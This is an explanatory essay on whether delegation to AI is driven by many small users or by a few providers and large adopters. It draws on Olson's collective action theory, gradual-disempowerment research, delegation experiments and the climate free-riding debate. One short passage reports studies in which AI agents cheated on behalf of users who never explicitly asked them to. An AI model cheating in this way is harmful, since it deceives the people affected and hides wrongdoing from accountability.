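# Who drives delegation to AI: a few providers and large adopters, or many small users

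## Delegation to AI and the logic of collective action

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. It ranges from writing an email to choosing whom a company hires or where it invests. Most single acts of delegation are harmless, and many are sensible. But some researchers argue that if people delegate enough work and enough decisions, they could lose much of their influence over the economy, culture and government, even though nobody planned the loss. People who take this concern seriously disagree about whether the overall amount of delegation depends on the many people who use AI or on the few companies and institutions that build it and bring it into workplaces. The answer affects what anyone could do about it. Advice to users would help little if users aren't the ones deciding, and rules for a few companies would help little if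 those companies are only meeting a demand that another supplier would soon meet.

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows why it is hard to say who drives delegation to AI. An office worker has to write a monthly sales report. Her word processor has an AI drafting function, which the software company switched on for every customer in its last update. Her employer has noticed how fast the function works and now expects the report by noon; it used to allow two days. She drafts the report with the function, corrects a few figures and sends it.

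In the narrow sense, the employee decided that an AI system would write the report, since she could have typed it herself. But then she would have missed the deadline her employer had set. The employer, in turn, might never have moved the deadline if the provider had not added the AI function, already running, to software the whole office used. If any one of these three decisions had gone differently, a person might well have written the report.

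A *provider* is a company that develops AI models and sells or gives access to them. A *large adopter* is an employer, platform or public body whose single decision puts AI into the work of many people. A *small user* is a person or small firm whose own choice has no noticeable effect on the total amount delegated. The office worker is a small user. Her employer is a large adopter if it has thousands of staff, but a small user if it has five. The software company is a provider if it built the model behind the drafting function, and a large adopter if it rents the model and offers it to its customers.

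### A loss that nobody has to intend

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the combined effect of delegation to AI could be to weaken people's influence over economies, cultures and states. They say these serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply weakens both kinds of influence. This can happen without any AI system plotting or any person seizing power, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, states fear falling behind their rivals, and individuals find AI useful. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others,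 as when companies turn economic power into political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. They base their case on mechanisms and historical parallels, such as states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The measures of human influence that would test it are so far mostly proposals.

This account leaves open who drives delegation. Kulveit and colleagues describe individuals and institutions following their local incentives, as the office worker does. But they also observe that companies building AI have a financial reason to resist some forms of regulation, which fits the view that a few powerful firms drive delegation.

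Economists have terms for results that nobody chose. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. The office worker saves two days by delegating her report. If the firm later finds that it needs fewer people who understand its sales, and those people lose their say in what it does, most of that harm falls on her colleagues. A *commons problem* arises when each party gains by using something shared, but all lose when everyone does. In the standard example, each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding an animal, but together they ruin the grass. *Free-riding* means sharing in a benefit while leaving others to provide it. The herders have this problem too, because preserving the grass requires limiting their animals, and each would rather leave that to the others.

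### Olson's theory of groups

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, examines whether anyone will contribute to a shared benefit. Olson argued that people in a large group will not act together to further a common interest, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it. He was challenging an assumption common in the social sciences of his day, that people with a common interest will generally act together to further it.

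Olson's argument begins with the *collective good*, which is anything that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once one member has it. A tariff is a collective good for the producers it protects because it raises the price for all of them, including those who didn't pay for the lobbying. The same tariff harms their customers, so a collective good for one group may be a collective evil for another. Each producer wants the tariff but would like the others to pay for it. Olson saw the same problem in competitive markets, where thousands of small firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but any firm that cut its output alone would lose sales and hardly move the price. He answered the objection that loyalty or ideology might overcome such calculations by noting that no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary donations, even though patriotism is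 about as strong as political motives get.

For the formal part, Olson used a group of property owners who want a tax rebate. Call the total gain to the group V_g and the gain to one member V_i. The member's share of the total gain is then F_i = V_i / V_g. If the campaign for the rebate costs C, a member who pays for all of it comes out ahead by

A_i = V_i − C

and so has reason to pay alone whenever V_i is greater than C. Since V_i equals F_i times V_g, dividing both sides by V_g gives

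F_i > C / V_g

A member will pay the whole cost, and let everyone else benefit for free, if that member's own part of the gain is worth more than the cost.

Suppose the rebate would save the owners one million dollars in total and the campaign costs 100,000 dollars. The fraction on the right is then 0.1. An owner of large estates who holds 15 percent of the property would save 150,000 dollars, so she could pay for the entire campaign and still be 50,000 dollars better off. If the same property were instead divided equally among a thousand owners of modest houses, each owner's share would be 0.001 and each would save 1,000 dollars. None of them would spend 100,000 dollars to save 1,000, so the campaign would never happen, although the owners as a group would have gained 900,000 dollars from it.

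Olson's types of group follow from the inequality. A *privileged group* has at least one member for whom it holds, such as the group of owners that includes the one with the large estate. Olson only presumed that such a group would get its collective good, because members who could each pay for it might all wait for someone else to do so, but he doubted that they would keep making this mistake for long.

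An *intermediate group* has no member who would pay alone, but it is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them is contributing. Imagine twelve owners with equal holdings. Each stands to save about 83,000 dollars, which is less than the campaign costs, but any two of them could split the bill and both come out ahead. They need some agreement, and each has an interest in driving a hard bargain. Olson's theory makes no prediction here, because an owner who considers dropping out risks the others noticing and dropping out too, and that risk may or may not keep everyone paying.

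In a *latent group*, like the thousand householders, no member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. Nobody reacts when someone fails to pay, so members have no reason to pay. Organising is also harder, since finding, persuading and coordinating a thousand people takes more work than a conversation among twelve.

There is no fixed number at which a group becomes latent. What counts is whether members can notice one another's conduct, and that depends partly on the information they have. Unequal size also matters, because a group of ten thousand may still be privileged if one member has a big enough stake. (The link between size and weakness is the contested part of the theory: Esteban and Ray (2001) set out conditions under which larger groups are the more effective ones.)

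The American sugar programme, which keeps the domestic price of sugar above the world price, is often used to illustrate collective action. Some undated lecture notes, *Collective Action*, work through the example with old figures. If the price difference is ten cents a pound, consumers pay an extra 2.5 to 3 billion dollars, or roughly ten dollars each. There are about 13,000 growers, but 17 large cane plantations in Florida produce more than half of the sugar, and each of them gains about 73.5 million dollars if the total is 2.5 billion. In Olson's inequality, one plantation's share of the gain is close to 3 percent, and it would profit from paying for the whole lobbying effort if that cost less than 73.5 million dollars. A consumer who spent an afternoon writing to Congress would put in more than ten dollars' worth of effort to save at most ten dollars. The arithmetic is rough because it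 assumes that growers collect every dollar that consumers lose, but a finer calculation would hardly close the gap between a plantation's gain and a consumer's.

### Why small groups fall short too

Olson thought that even small groups usually provide too little of a collective good. The inequality shows whether a member will provide *some* of the good, but not how much.

The owner with 15 percent of the property keeps 15 cents of every dollar that the group gains. If a bigger campaign wins a bigger rebate, but with diminishing returns, she will stop spending once another dollar on the campaign brings the group less than about 6.67 dollars, because her own share is then less than the dollar she spends. In Olson's notation, with T for the amount of the good, she stops where F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT. The group would do best to continue until another dollar brought in only one dollar. All the spending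 between those two points would benefit the group, but no member has a reason to do it.

The other result is that the cost falls on the larger owner. A neighbour with 10 percent of the property would add a dollar to the campaign only if it brought the group at least ten dollars, and no such opportunities remain once the larger owner has spent what she wants to. He therefore contributes nothing and still gets the full rebate on his own property. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he said he meant no moral judgement by the word. The larger owner can't easily make the neighbour contribute by threatening to spend less, because he knows she would lose more than he would. Olson thought the same pattern might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the cost of alliances such as NATO. He also acknowledged that real cases are milder than the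 model, partly because a member who has already paid a lot becomes less willing to pay more.

So a few large members may act where many small ones would not, but they may still do far less than would be best for them all.

### Selective incentives

Many large groups do organise, although the theory implies that they cannot. Olson explains this by *selective incentives*, which are rewards given only to those who contribute to the group's effort, or penalties imposed only on those who do not. The state punishes people who do not pay taxes, and a trade union can make membership a condition of employment. Other groups use rewards. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), describes farm organisations that collect their dues out of the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives, and medical and legal associations that offer their members journals, insurance and referrals. On this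 account, a doctor may join for the insurance, and her dues also pay for the association's lobbying.

Not every group can use selective incentives. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket. Consumers share an interest in lower prices, but Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for that interest. He thought that established and well-paid groups can obtain selective incentives more easily, and that collective action therefore tends to favour people who are already well placed.

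All of this assumes that people mainly pursue their own advantage. Olson thought this was a fair approximation for groups with an economic purpose, but conceded that his theory was less useful for churches and charities. This limitation matters here because some people who want to preserve human influence may have motives other than their own gain.

### Causing delegation and changing its rules

Olson's types of group bear most directly on who can organise to change the rules under which work is delegated to AI. Knowing which groups can organise does not show which groups cause the delegation, that is, whose choices would have to be different for less work to go to AI.

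Millions of small users could cause nearly all of the delegation, by choosing to use AI when they didn't have to, and still have no influence on AI laws, because a group that large is latent unless something other than a shared interest holds it together. Proof that providers lobby successfully would not show that they caused the delegation, since they might be protecting a market that customer demand would have created anyway.

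Olson observed that companies in one industry are rivals in the market, where one firm's sales come at another's expense, but allies in politics, where a tax cut for the industry benefits them all and every extra supporter helps. Cooperation to limit output is also more fragile than cooperation to lobby. If all but one of the firms agree to produce less, the remaining firm can take the sales the others gave up, whereas a lobby can usually succeed with some members missing. AI companies that compete fiercely may therefore still be able to work together in politics, and a well-funded joint lobby doesn't show that they could agree to sell less.

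The office worker may be one of the causes of her report's delegation to AI, along with her employer and the software company, yet have almost no power over the rules that govern all three. A provider or an employer with a large enough stake might satisfy Olson's inequality even though she does not.

One view is that many small users create a commons problem, in which each delegates work to AI for good reasons, but their combined choices reduce human influence and no single user could change that by holding back. The rival view is that a few providers and large adopters decide how much people delegate, through market power, lobbying and control of the available options.

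## The view that many small users create a commons problem

In the commons view, humans lose influence through the combined effect of ordinary decisions like the office worker's. Delegating her report saves her two days, and the harm from one delegated report is too small for anyone to notice. Millions of other people make the same calculation about their own tasks.

### What users would be depleting

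A commons problem needs a shared resource that people can use up, as herders can use up a pasture. Workers' bargaining power may be one such resource with AI. Employees can put pressure on employers who need their labor by striking, or by refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI offers an alternative, and harmful industries to find competent AI workers easily. When an employee hands a task to AI and the result is good enough, her employer learns that the task doesn't need a person. That slightly weakens the position of everyone who does similar work, including those who never use AI. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task also have less reason to invest in the skills for it, so the supply of skilled people can shrink before AI can fully replace them.

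The ability to check what AI produces is also a shared resource. Readers of the sales report rely on someone having compared its figures with the records, and people need practice to do that well. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls human deliberation a "public good that atrophies through disuse". Sahoo is writing about governments and similar institutions, but an office could lose its competence in the same way. Each writer who skips the check saves some effort, but everyone who later needs a colleague able to spot a mistake is worse off.

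Institutions that need people are a third candidate. States depend on their citizens for more than taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues mention officials who apply rules with some discretion, soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and a public that mostly obeys the law without coercion. They also think states expanded schooling and political rights partly to get educated workers and motivated armies. This case is the hardest to blame on small users, because the government decides whether to automate its tax office or its army. Small users contribute only indirectly, by helping to shift income, and with it tax revenue, from wages to AI profits.

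### Why a user delegates anyway

Suppose that delegating a task gains the user b and costs society d, and that n people, including the user, share this cost equally. Her own share is d/n, so she delegates if

b > d/n

while society as a whole loses if

b < d

If n = 1,000, b = 1 and d = 5, the user's share of the harm is 0.005, so she gains 0.995 overall. The other 999 people together lose 4.995, so the group as a whole loses 4.

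If all 1,000 people delegate one task each, every user gains 1 from her own task and loses 0.005 from each of the 1,000 tasks, or 5 in total. Everyone ends up 4 worse off than if nobody had delegated. But a user who alone held back would give up a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 0.005, and would end up at −4.995. Delegating is her best choice even if she understands this, so the commons view doesn't depend on users being careless or badly informed.

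Holding back is a contribution to a collective good in Olson's sense. The user gives up b and the group gains d, so by Olson's inequality she would hold back on her own only if her share of d were greater than b/d, which is one fifth here. Her share is one thousandth. An organisation that bore more than a fifth of the harm would have a reason to stop, although competition between firms might change that.

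The user's interest and society's conflict only when d lies between 1 and 1,000. If d is below 1, delegation does more good than harm. If it is above 1,000, her own share of the harm is enough to deter her. The figure of 5 is invented, and the argument depends on the real value, which could differ greatly between tasks, or stay near zero until a great many people delegate and then rise steeply.

### A model of delegation and checking

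Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a model in which users damage the quality of AI-assisted work that they all rely on. Users can check the output when a task calls for it or accept it by default. Hila expects them to switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much work checking takes. Those who care mainly about volume gradually come to accept everything, because errors are hard to notice in fluent, confident text.

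Hila treats the choice as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do better if nobody defects than if everyone does. Defecting here means delegating without proper checks. A user does best if she defects while others check, less well if everyone checks, worse if everyone defects, and worst if she alone checks.

To explain why people get stuck, Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur showed that an inferior technology with many users can be a better choice than a superior one with few, because users benefit from what others have already learned and from being compatible with them. In Hila's version, the utility of a user who takes path A, meaning heavy delegation, is

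U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r n_A

Here P_A is the quality of the result and C_A is the effort it takes, so the first term is quality per unit of effort. The number of people who delegate in this way is n_A, and r is what each user gains when one more person makes the same choice, so r n_A grows as delegation spreads.

Quality falls with the number of people who delegate for two reasons. Errors that nobody caught spread as people build on one another's unchecked work. People who stop doing a task themselves also become worse at judging whether someone else, or an AI system, has done it well. (Hila writes that quality may rise at first and drop only after a threshold, but the condition attached to the formula, ∂P_A/∂n_A < 0, makes it fall from the first user onwards. Lock-in can follow in either case.)

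Hila gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how lock-in follows. There are 1,000 users, and quality runs from 0 to 1. Delegating takes 1 unit of effort and gives a quality of 0.9 when hardly anyone else delegates, but 0.2 when everyone does. Checking takes 3 units of effort and always gives a quality of 0.9, or 0.3 per unit of effort. The example assumes that people who check also benefit when others make the same choice, and sets r, the benefit from each such person, at 0.0003 for both groups. This adds about 0.3 to a user's payoff if everyone else makes the same choice, and almost nothing if hardly anyone does.

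| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The user delegates | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The user checks | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Delegating gives a user a higher payoff in both columns, so everyone delegates and gets 0.5, although each would get 0.6 if they all checked. A user who goes back to checking while the others delegate drops to 0.3.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were zero, a user surrounded by delegators would get 0.2 from delegating and 0.3 from checking, so some people would return to checking without outside pressure. If r were 0.001, a society where everyone checked would stay that way, because each person would get 1.3 from checking and only 0.9 from switching to delegation. People could still get stuck if they all started out delegating, but they would only need to coordinate once to escape. With the numbers in the table, somebody would have to keep enforcing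 checking.

The source of r therefore matters. Part of it may be the convenience of working the same way as one's colleagues. But the office worker's main reward for doing what everyone does is meeting the noon deadline, which her employer set. Providers also influence how much effort delegation takes and how reliable the output looks. Hila recognises some of this, arguing that AI companies profit from heavy use and can increase it by making output seem trustworthy without making it easier to verify. Hila also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who described people adjusting their goals to suit technology they had no part in designing. The formula leaves all of this out. It can describe how small users respond to their circumstances, but others may be responsible for those circumstances.

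Hila does not test the model with data or a simulation, and assumes the order of the payoffs, the fall in quality, the loss of skill and the value of r. Hila also thinks it plausible that a lasting minority of careful users would prevent full lock-in, or that organisations would notice the falling quality and impose rules. The model shows how a commons problem could arise from sensible individual choices, but does not estimate how likely that is.

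### How far *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the view

Kulveit and colleagues describe people and institutions following their local incentives, which fits a commons reading. So does their warning that decision-makers "who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." When they discuss culture, they describe something close to Hila's r. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, "not using these systems becomes increasingly costly to individuals", and some parts of culture may become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

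But the actors in these passages are mainly firms keeping up with competitors and states that fear rivals, not small users. A few large parties can also create a commons problem, as fishing fleets that share one sea can, so this evidence supports the claim that nobody intends the result but not the claim that small users produce it. Individuals are the main actors only in culture, where people turn to AI for friendship, romance, therapy or teaching because it is patient and always available.

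Other passages give companies a more active role. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to use their growing wealth "to shape both policy and public opinion" in favour of replacing people, which would make the firms wealthier still. They compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and cultural attitudes. They also note that companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites. This differs from the standard commons example, in which no herder controls what the others hear about the state of the pasture.

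They also point to existing rules that favor delegating to AI over hiring people. An employer who hires a person must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, but one who uses AI faces few equivalent costs. In the example, this raises b for an employer who delegates, and legislators could lower it by changing the rules.

Kulveit and colleagues don't fully adopt the rival view either. They say the debate about AI concentrating power in a small group overlooks the possibility that people hand much of this power to AI systems and nobody keeps it. Their argument depends on incentives pushing in the same direction at every level. It doesn't depend on small users being the main cause, or show that they are.

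### An experiment in which non-users gained

Everything so far depends on the assumption that delegation harms other people. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran a negotiation experiment that let them look for effects on people who didn't delegate.

In the experiment, 243 people played three trading games in 81 groups of three. Players held coloured chips, and each player privately knew what each colour was worth to her. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two decided whether to accept it. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. After nine turns, the players kept any increase in the value of their chips, so two people who valued colours differently could both gain from a trade.

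In each game, all three players had access to the same kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate chose and made the move for the player. The order of the games was random, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three kinds of help. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see their decision.

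Zhu and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which 216 people played without AI, in groups that achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084, but the improvement could be due to chance, since the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. The Advisor and the Coach made little difference, with increases of 0.006 and 0.026. Players often wrote their own offers or made the Advisor's suggestions more cautious.

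The most important result for the commons view is that players who could have used the Delegate to make an offer, but never did, scored higher than individuals in the games without AI. They averaged 0.218, compared with 0.179, a difference of 21.6 percent. They also did slightly better than the players who used it, who averaged 0.201. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate proposed better trades than people usually do, and that the other players benefited from accepting them.

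This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The p-value for the non-users' gain was 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Zhu and colleagues call the benefit to others "robust" in their introduction, but later warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play without help. The Advisor games support that warning, because players there accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers as in the Delegate games (158 against 160), yet the non-users gained nothing. The comparison group also came from an earlier study. Finally, players didn't know when they were dealing with AI, and might have been more suspicious of the same offers if they had known.

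If the benefit is real, it reverses the sign of d. Suppose a user dislikes giving up control, so she loses 1 by delegating (b = −1), but society gains 5 (d = −5). Her share of that benefit is 0.005, so she doesn't delegate, and society misses out on a net gain of 4. Zhu and colleagues describe a dilemma of this kind, in which people delegate too little. Private and social interests still diverge, but the remedy is to encourage delegation.

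A nine-turn game can't show whether people become worse at negotiating after years of leaving it to AI, or whether employers stop needing negotiators. Delegating a negotiation could help the other party today and weaken human bargaining power later. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that every act of delegation harms others, so anyone who argues for a commons problem needs to show which kinds do.

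Other experiments have had mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members acted through an agent they had chosen or programmed beforehand, perhaps because this stopped them from reacting emotionally to one another, but the gains were very unequal. In other studies, delegation made people more likely to cheat, especially when they could get the agent to cheat without explicitly asking it to. The paper also describes a model of repeated votes on public budgets in which AI delegates stood in for absent voters. In that model, delegation made influence more equal, although it supposedly erodes such equality.

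These experiments also give reason to doubt that users want to delegate. Only 19 percent of Zhu and colleagues' participants said they would choose the Delegate for another game, while 44 percent preferred the Advisor and 21 percent wanted no AI. Most participants in the shared-target experiments also said they would rather play for themselves. Still, players with access to the Delegate used it for almost half of their offers, and saving two days at work is more attractive than a slightly better trade in a game. But if b is small or negative for many people, their own wishes can't explain widespread delegation, and evidence on who introduces AI at work becomes more important.

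### Remedies

If the commons view is right, appeals to individual conscience will achieve little. Remedies will have to change what users gain by delegating or what other people expect of them.

Hila proposes two remedies. Colleagues can discuss how to use AI and commit themselves to checking and disclosure, which creates an obligation that a private resolution would not. This is easiest in small groups, as Olson's theory would suggest. For larger groups, Hila proposes relying on institutions that can require users to disclose AI use and record where information came from, and can audit their work and penalise violations.

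A government could also charge for delegation. In the example, a charge of 4.995 would make the user bear the full cost of 5, and since she gains only 1, she would do the task herself. Someone who gained 10 would pay the charge and delegate, and society would still be 5 better off. But the government would need to know d for each kind of task, and in some cases it should subsidize delegation instead.

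Kulveit and colleagues suggest a broader progressive tax on revenue from AI, which would also fund human participation in important sectors, along with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. Sahoo would require people to deliberate on important government decisions even where AI is faster, to preserve their capacity to do so. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards weaker than this requirement delayed an irreversible loss of that capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but these figures come from assumptions about how institutions behave.

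Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and a country that restrains itself may lose power to one that doesn't. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with the systems now replacing people. These delegates would reduce the harm by changing what people delegate rather than how much.

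Even if small users cause the problem, it may be more practical for a government to apply such measures to the few companies that supply those users. For example, it could collect a charge on delegation from providers, much as governments collect fuel duty from suppliers instead of from each driver.

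## The view that a few providers and large adopters drive delegation

People who see delegation as a commons problem usually take the user's benefit from delegating, b, as given, but someone else has often set it. The office worker uses the drafting function mainly to meet the noon deadline, which her employer chose. Suppose that delegating is worth 1 to each of 1,000 employees when reports are due at noon, but −0.2 when they have two days, because they would rather write their own. The employer could stop all 1,000 from delegating by restoring the old two-day deadline, while an employee who decides on her own to stop delegating changes only her own use and misses the noon deadline.

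A provider can affect far more people at once. When a software company switches on an AI function in an update, it makes delegation easier in every office that uses the software. It also sets the price and decides how hard the function is to turn off. It earns money when people delegate, so it has a reason to use this influence to increase the total amount of delegation. On this view, users mostly respond to choices that a few providers and large adopters have already made. Those few also have more say than users over the law, and Olson's theory may explain why.

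### A rule worth 10 billion dollars

Imagine a law that frees providers from liability when their AI systems make mistakes. It would raise providers' profits by 10 billion dollars in total, partly because they could now sell AI for tasks where they had feared expensive claims. A successful campaign for the law costs 100 million dollars. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.) By Olson's inequality, a provider has reason to pay for the whole campaign if its share of the gain is greater than

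C / V_g = 100 million / 10 billion = 0.01

A provider with 20 percent of the gain would receive 2 billion dollars and come out 1.9 billion ahead, even if its rivals contributed nothing. A provider with 2 percent would still receive twice what it spent.

The law also means that users get no compensation for the mistakes. Each of the 1.2 billion users loses ten dollars, for a total of 12 billion dollars. That is more than the providers gain, and the users could match the providers' 100-million-dollar campaign for about eight cents each. But no user would spend 100 million dollars to save ten dollars, and one user's eight cents would not noticeably change the outcome. Each user's share of the group's loss is ten million times too small to satisfy the inequality.

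An employer that pays for 100,000 of these users might bear their losses itself, but a million dollars is still far too little to justify paying for the opposing campaign. An insurer that stood to lose 300 million dollars in claims it could no longer recover from providers could profitably pay for the campaign alone. Olson's theory therefore implies that providers can lose, but that they will mostly be fighting other organisations with large stakes, and that users will benefit only when one of those organisations happens to want the same thing.

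One of the argument's three premises is that stakes are unequal. If a thousand small developers shared the 10 billion dollars equally, each would have a tenth of a percent, and the providers would be a latent group too. This could happen if AI models became so cheap to build and run that thousands of companies sold them.

The argument also assumes that providers want the same law. They would probably agree about liability or a tax on automation, but other rules would divide them. For example, an established company could afford an expensive licence for AI developers more easily than a newcomer could. If such a rule gave three providers 10 billion dollars and cost four others 6 billion, each of the four would lose about 1.5 billion and have a strong reason to oppose it. Divided providers may also seek users as allies.

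The remaining premise is that policy responds to effort. The example assumes that the campaign is certain to succeed and that the law would otherwise fail. If the campaign has only a probability p of changing the result, a provider pays for all of it when

F_i > C / (p × V_g)

If p is 0.1, a provider needs to receive more than 10 percent of the gain for the campaign to be worth paying for. If p is 0.01, even a monopolist would have no reason to pay. A government might pass the law anyway because voters like cheap AI, in which case p is zero and the campaign wastes money. Whether AI companies' election spending has raised p is an empirical question.

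Even if all three premises hold, the law increases delegation only by making providers willing to sell AI for riskier tasks, and someone still has to buy that AI.

### Who steers technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that a new technology can replace workers or make them more useful, and that people with enough wealth and standing to carry out their own vision usually decide which. In medieval Europe, better ploughs and mills raised output, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. In the early decades of British industrialisation, factory owners mechanised the textile trade while most workers' wages hardly rose. Wages caught up later, as new industries needed more labour and workers gained the power to bargain.

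Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize persuasion. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, used his reputation to raise money for a sea-level canal across Panama, although experienced engineers doubted it was feasible. The company collapsed, and roughly 20,000 people died during the work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the leaders of large technology companies now receive similar deference, and have steered AI towards automation and surveillance when they could have aimed to make workers more capable.

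This differs from Olson's account, in which a sugar grower knows he wants a higher price and pays someone to lobby for it. Lesseps, by contrast, believed in his canal. Similarly, an executive who sincerely thinks AI's purpose is to replace labour may push it in that direction without any campaign, and politicians and investors who admire her may follow.

The historical cases are good evidence that powerful people can decide who benefits from a technology, but weaker evidence about who decides how much it is used. A textile manufacturer who refused to mechanise would probably have lost business to competitors who mechanised, so competition may have determined the number of power looms even where owners set wages. Small users may also have steered other technologies that Acemoglu and Johnson had no reason to include.

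Some readers of Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar view by asking who would gain the influence that others lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states will have less reason to look after their citizens once they no longer need their labour, but argues that power would pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials. A few countries and a few AI companies would dominate, and it is hard to see how the people running them could also lose control unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers or owners did not intend. The essay distinguishes this concentration of power from a coup carried out with AI's help, which would leave power with even fewer people and which it treats as more worrying.

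Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that the people at the top are safe. They expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A president in that position could sign every decision while making very few, somewhat as constitutional monarchs do now. But formal rights can be very valuable even to people who understand little of what is done in their name. Most shareholders have only a vague idea of how their companies work, yet they still receive dividends, partly because they can replace managers who ignore their interests. Whether they could still do this if the managers were AI systems depends a lot on alignment, so some of the disagreement is about alignment.

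The people who gain power from delegation may not be the people who caused it. A farmer can get rich because a city has grown out to her fields, even if she did nothing to make it grow. Shareholders could likewise profit from delegation that millions of users chose freely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect a few winners, but that would support the claim that a few actors drive delegation only if those winners also control how much work AI takes over.

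### The parallel dispute about climate policy

Political scientists disagree in a similar way about climate policy, and they have several decades of it to examine. Most have treated climate change as a commons problem between countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government would prefer that others cut theirs. The rival explanation is *distributive conflict*, a struggle between the winners and losers from a policy. Climate policy threatens coal and oil companies and helps companies that make wind turbines. On this account, a government's policy depends mainly on which side is stronger at home.

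In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue for an explanation based on distributive conflict. They check the commons account against quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and find the evidence for it weak given its influence. Later debate has mostly been about two of the claims they attribute to that account. One is that governments will do more when others do more and less when others do less. The other is that governments will not act until a formal agreement limits free-riding.

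The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits for richer countries, provides a test of both. In 2001 the United States, then the world's largest emitter, announced it would not ratify the treaty. The European Union, Japan and Canada still ratified it in 2002 and Russia in 2004, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. If these governments had been worried mainly about free-riding, the US withdrawal would have given them a good reason to abandon the treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty has dealt with free-riding.

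Weaker versions of the commons account are harder to test. If free-riding only makes governments less ambitious, a weak climate law fits the account, but it also fits distributive conflict, because a strong coal lobby would produce the same law. Aklin and Mildenberger think the existing evidence is often consistent with both explanations, and that distributive conflict can explain the record without free-riding.

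*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three later experiments, run in ten countries with large carbon emissions, on whether one government's climate pledge affects public opinion in another. Unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious policy abroad. Pledges to act only if others do, which a government worried about free-riders might sensibly make, did not. Neither side's explanation fits this result well. If people wanted to free-ride, a firm promise from another country should have made them want less from their own government, and if they cared only about conflicts at home, it should have made no difference. However, the experiments measured opinion, and governments may behave differently.

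### What a free-riding model predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. They say that standard models of collective action do not imply that countries will reciprocate or that they will fail to act without a treaty. If so, evidence against either pattern has no bearing on whether the models are right.

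Olson's property owners help explain the objection. The woman with 15 percent of the property pays for the tax campaign without any agreement, because she saves more than it costs. A large country could cut its emissions for the same reason, so the theory predicts some climate policy without a treaty, although less than would be best for everyone.

Reciprocity need not appear either. The neighbour with 10 percent of the property contributes nothing *because* the larger owner has already spent so much. If she spent less, he might find it worthwhile to spend something himself. Economists call such efforts *substitutes*, meaning that when one party does more, the others have reason to do less. On this logic, other countries should have responded to the American exit from Kyoto by doing more, if they responded at all. Their decision to carry on is therefore weak evidence against free-riding.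 (In Olson's intermediate groups, reciprocity is possible but not certain.)

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, whose title states their position. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Kennard and Schnakenberg may be right that Kyoto doesn't refute the commons account. But that account is consistent with both action and inaction, with or without a treaty, so it needs other evidence before anyone should treat it as the standard explanation. An obvious place to look would be substitution, where countries do less when others do more.

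### Free-riding and learning together

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, looked for substitution, where countries do less as others do more, but found that a country was more likely to pass a climate law in years after other countries had passed many. The data cover climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. If the number of laws elsewhere was 10 percent higher, a country's chance of passing one the following year was about 2.6 percentage points higher, against an average chance of 33.5 percent. Two indices of environmental policy strictness showed the same positive relationship.

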